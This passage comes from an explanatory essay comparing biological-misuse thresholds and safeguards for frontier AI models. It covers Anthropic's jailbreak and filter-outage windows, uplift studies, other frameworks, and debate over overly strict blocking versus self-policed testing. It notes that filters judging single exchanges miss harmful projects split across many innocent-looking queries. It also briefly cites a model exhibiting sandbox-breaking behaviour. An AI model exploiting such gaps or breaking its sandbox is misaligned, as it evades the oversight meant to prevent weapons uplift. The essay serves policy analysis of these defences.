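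The assumption affects how large a gap in the defences a company can accept. Anthropic had predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Against a long project this is decent protection. A person who hit a new problem on each of thirty days, spread over several months, would usually find the model closed to them. Against a person who needs one answer it is poor protection, since they could simply wait a week or two. (In the event, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak between May 2025 and the February report, though it was slower than it had hoped to fix those that its own testers found.)

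A much longer gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biology filters were inactive for 11 months on exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. In February the company had written that it would consider a filter outage somewhat worse than a period with a working jailbreak, and that it expected outages to be rare. Contractors, not the general public, had access, and the 133 million exchanges presumably covered every subject. But 11 months is long enough for the sustained help that ASL-3 is meant to prevent.

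Anthropic's main tool also does not match the harm the company has in mind. Its filters check what users write and what the model replies during the exchange, so they act mostly on single answers. Spotting a project spread over many innocent-looking questions requires looking at many exchanges together. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would also review conversations afterwards, then gave this less emphasis because the results had not been actionable enough. It believes its filters also limit the value of piecemeal questioning, though it later concluded in its own report on misuse that filters alone were not enough.

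### Other ways to set a threshold

In July 2026, Amazon researchers and outside specialists proposed a stricter procedure in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Before a study begins, developers would define who counts as a non-expert, which parts of a project the study covers, and how much improvement counts as "material uplift".

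A trial of the procedure used an unreleased model and 527 participants with a little relevant training. Some participants used only a search engine to plan a hypothetical attack, some used the model, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

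In biology, the plans made with the model did not improve enough overall to count as material uplift. Yet 96% of them drew on at least one conversation that the researchers classed as scientific instruction, and experts rated 19% of the results as equal to an expert's teaching or better. Nearly every plan therefore met the criterion closest to a single unsafe answer, which is useful evidence that a model can give alarming replies without providing material uplift. The 96% figure is crude, though, because the researchers identified instruction by looking for keywords that a harmless explanation would often contain.

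Gupta and colleagues act only when they have shown a gain, whereas Anthropic applies ASL-3 when it can't rule one out. Their rule also sets so many conditions that a real but moderate gain could easily fail to meet them, so a finding of "no material uplift" doesn't mean that a model is safe.

Their results also depended on which experts they believed. One criterion compared the plans' estimated chance of causing mass casualties with a limit based on past attempts, which was 4% for biology. Scientists put the chance at 2.6% on average, and terrorism specialists at 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure, which kept biology under the limit. This was reasonable because a plan must work scientifically as well as operationally, but both groups were guessing about plans that nobody would carry out. The historical record offers little to check their guesses against. Of 89 known biological plots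 with apparent intent to release an agent, 23 led to the use of one and none caused 100 casualties.

Radiological weapons were the only field with significant uplift, and Anthropic had set that field aside because materials are the main obstacle. The two positions are compatible because a model can considerably improve a written plan without helping its author obtain the materials.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks a risk developers should not accept. The laboratory found that no model it tested had crossed a red line. In biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line, and it said that firmer claims would need more detailed threat models. Because the yellow line is only a warning, a company that cannot rule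 out having crossed it can study the model more closely before restricting anything.

Pannu and colleagues start from the model's abilities rather than from a user. Their "capabilities of concern" adapt the older idea of dual-use research of concern. They would have developers check before release for only the few biological capabilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of a pandemic. The approach suits specialised models that design biological molecules, because those models do the design work themselves. It leaves more questions open for chatbots, because an explanation gives someone a capability only if they can act on it.

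Governments have mostly influenced how developers test their models. Gupta and colleagues compare six frameworks, including draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft covers the whole chain of tasks that leads to harm and what a model adds to existing tools. It describes how to test whether a model gives actionable guidance but sets no limit. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but Anthropic still decided whether to release it.

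| Approach | Who or what it assesses | Unit of harm | When it calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Dozens of queries over weeks or months | When it can't rule out significant help |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Teams with expert support | A research project | When the company judges that the model has crossed the line |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices | Help with creating a known threat | When the company judges it likely enough, as a precaution |
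| Gupta and colleagues | People with a little relevant training | A complete written plan | When a study demonstrates material uplift |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Actors of differing ability | A threat scenario | In stages, at a yellow and then a red line |
| Pannu and colleagues | The model itself | A capability with pandemic-scale consequences | Before release, if the model has the capability |

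None of the six uses a single answer as its unit of assessment, partly because of the evidence and partly for convenience. A developer can test whether a model helps with a plan or a project, but finding the rare answer that matters would mean searching through endless possible answers.

### Too cautious for science, or too reliant on companies' own tests

Precautions hinder biologists' work every day, whether or not the risk is real. Anthropic's adjustments suggest that its first settings were too strict. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut by about 85% the number of biology requests its Fable 5 model blocked, to reduce false alarms. The model still barred virology and toxicology, so a large share of the earlier blocks must have been on other subjects.

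The next reduction in blocked requests was smaller. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks. Many scientists can then get a weaker answer from Opus 5, an older model, or apply through their institutions for access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions. Those whose work falls under the narrower restrictions may get no help at all.

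Besides objecting to the strictness, Peppin and colleagues would focus on models built or adapted for biology rather than on general-purpose models as a class. They also think policymakers should first establish more precisely how a model leads to physical harm. The Active Site result and the forecasters' modest expectation for a repeat give this view some support. But a company that waited for a precise account would have to release several generations of models in the meantime, and general-purpose models now outscore human specialists on tests of practical virology.

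Other critics think the thresholds are too easy for a company to manage. Zvi agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 and thinks such decisions usually turn out well, but he complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. He fears that each model will look like a small step from the last, so no single comparison will ever trigger the threshold. A limit fixed in advance would prevent this, which is the best argument for the procedure that Gupta and colleagues propose, though they expect to have to recalibrate their limits as models improve.

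MCNAIR reports that when it reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test it knew of for the novel-weapons threshold dated from 28 May 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. A test designed for one model may be too easy for a later one, and the company chooses when to replace it. Outsiders have trouble judging any of this from published documents. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's report met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

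At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside checks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and regulators could block a model's release or training if they found the risk unacceptable. The proposal covers AI in general. In biology, regulators would have to decide, as companies do now, how much help is too much and whether to require proof that a model is dangerous or proof that it is safe.
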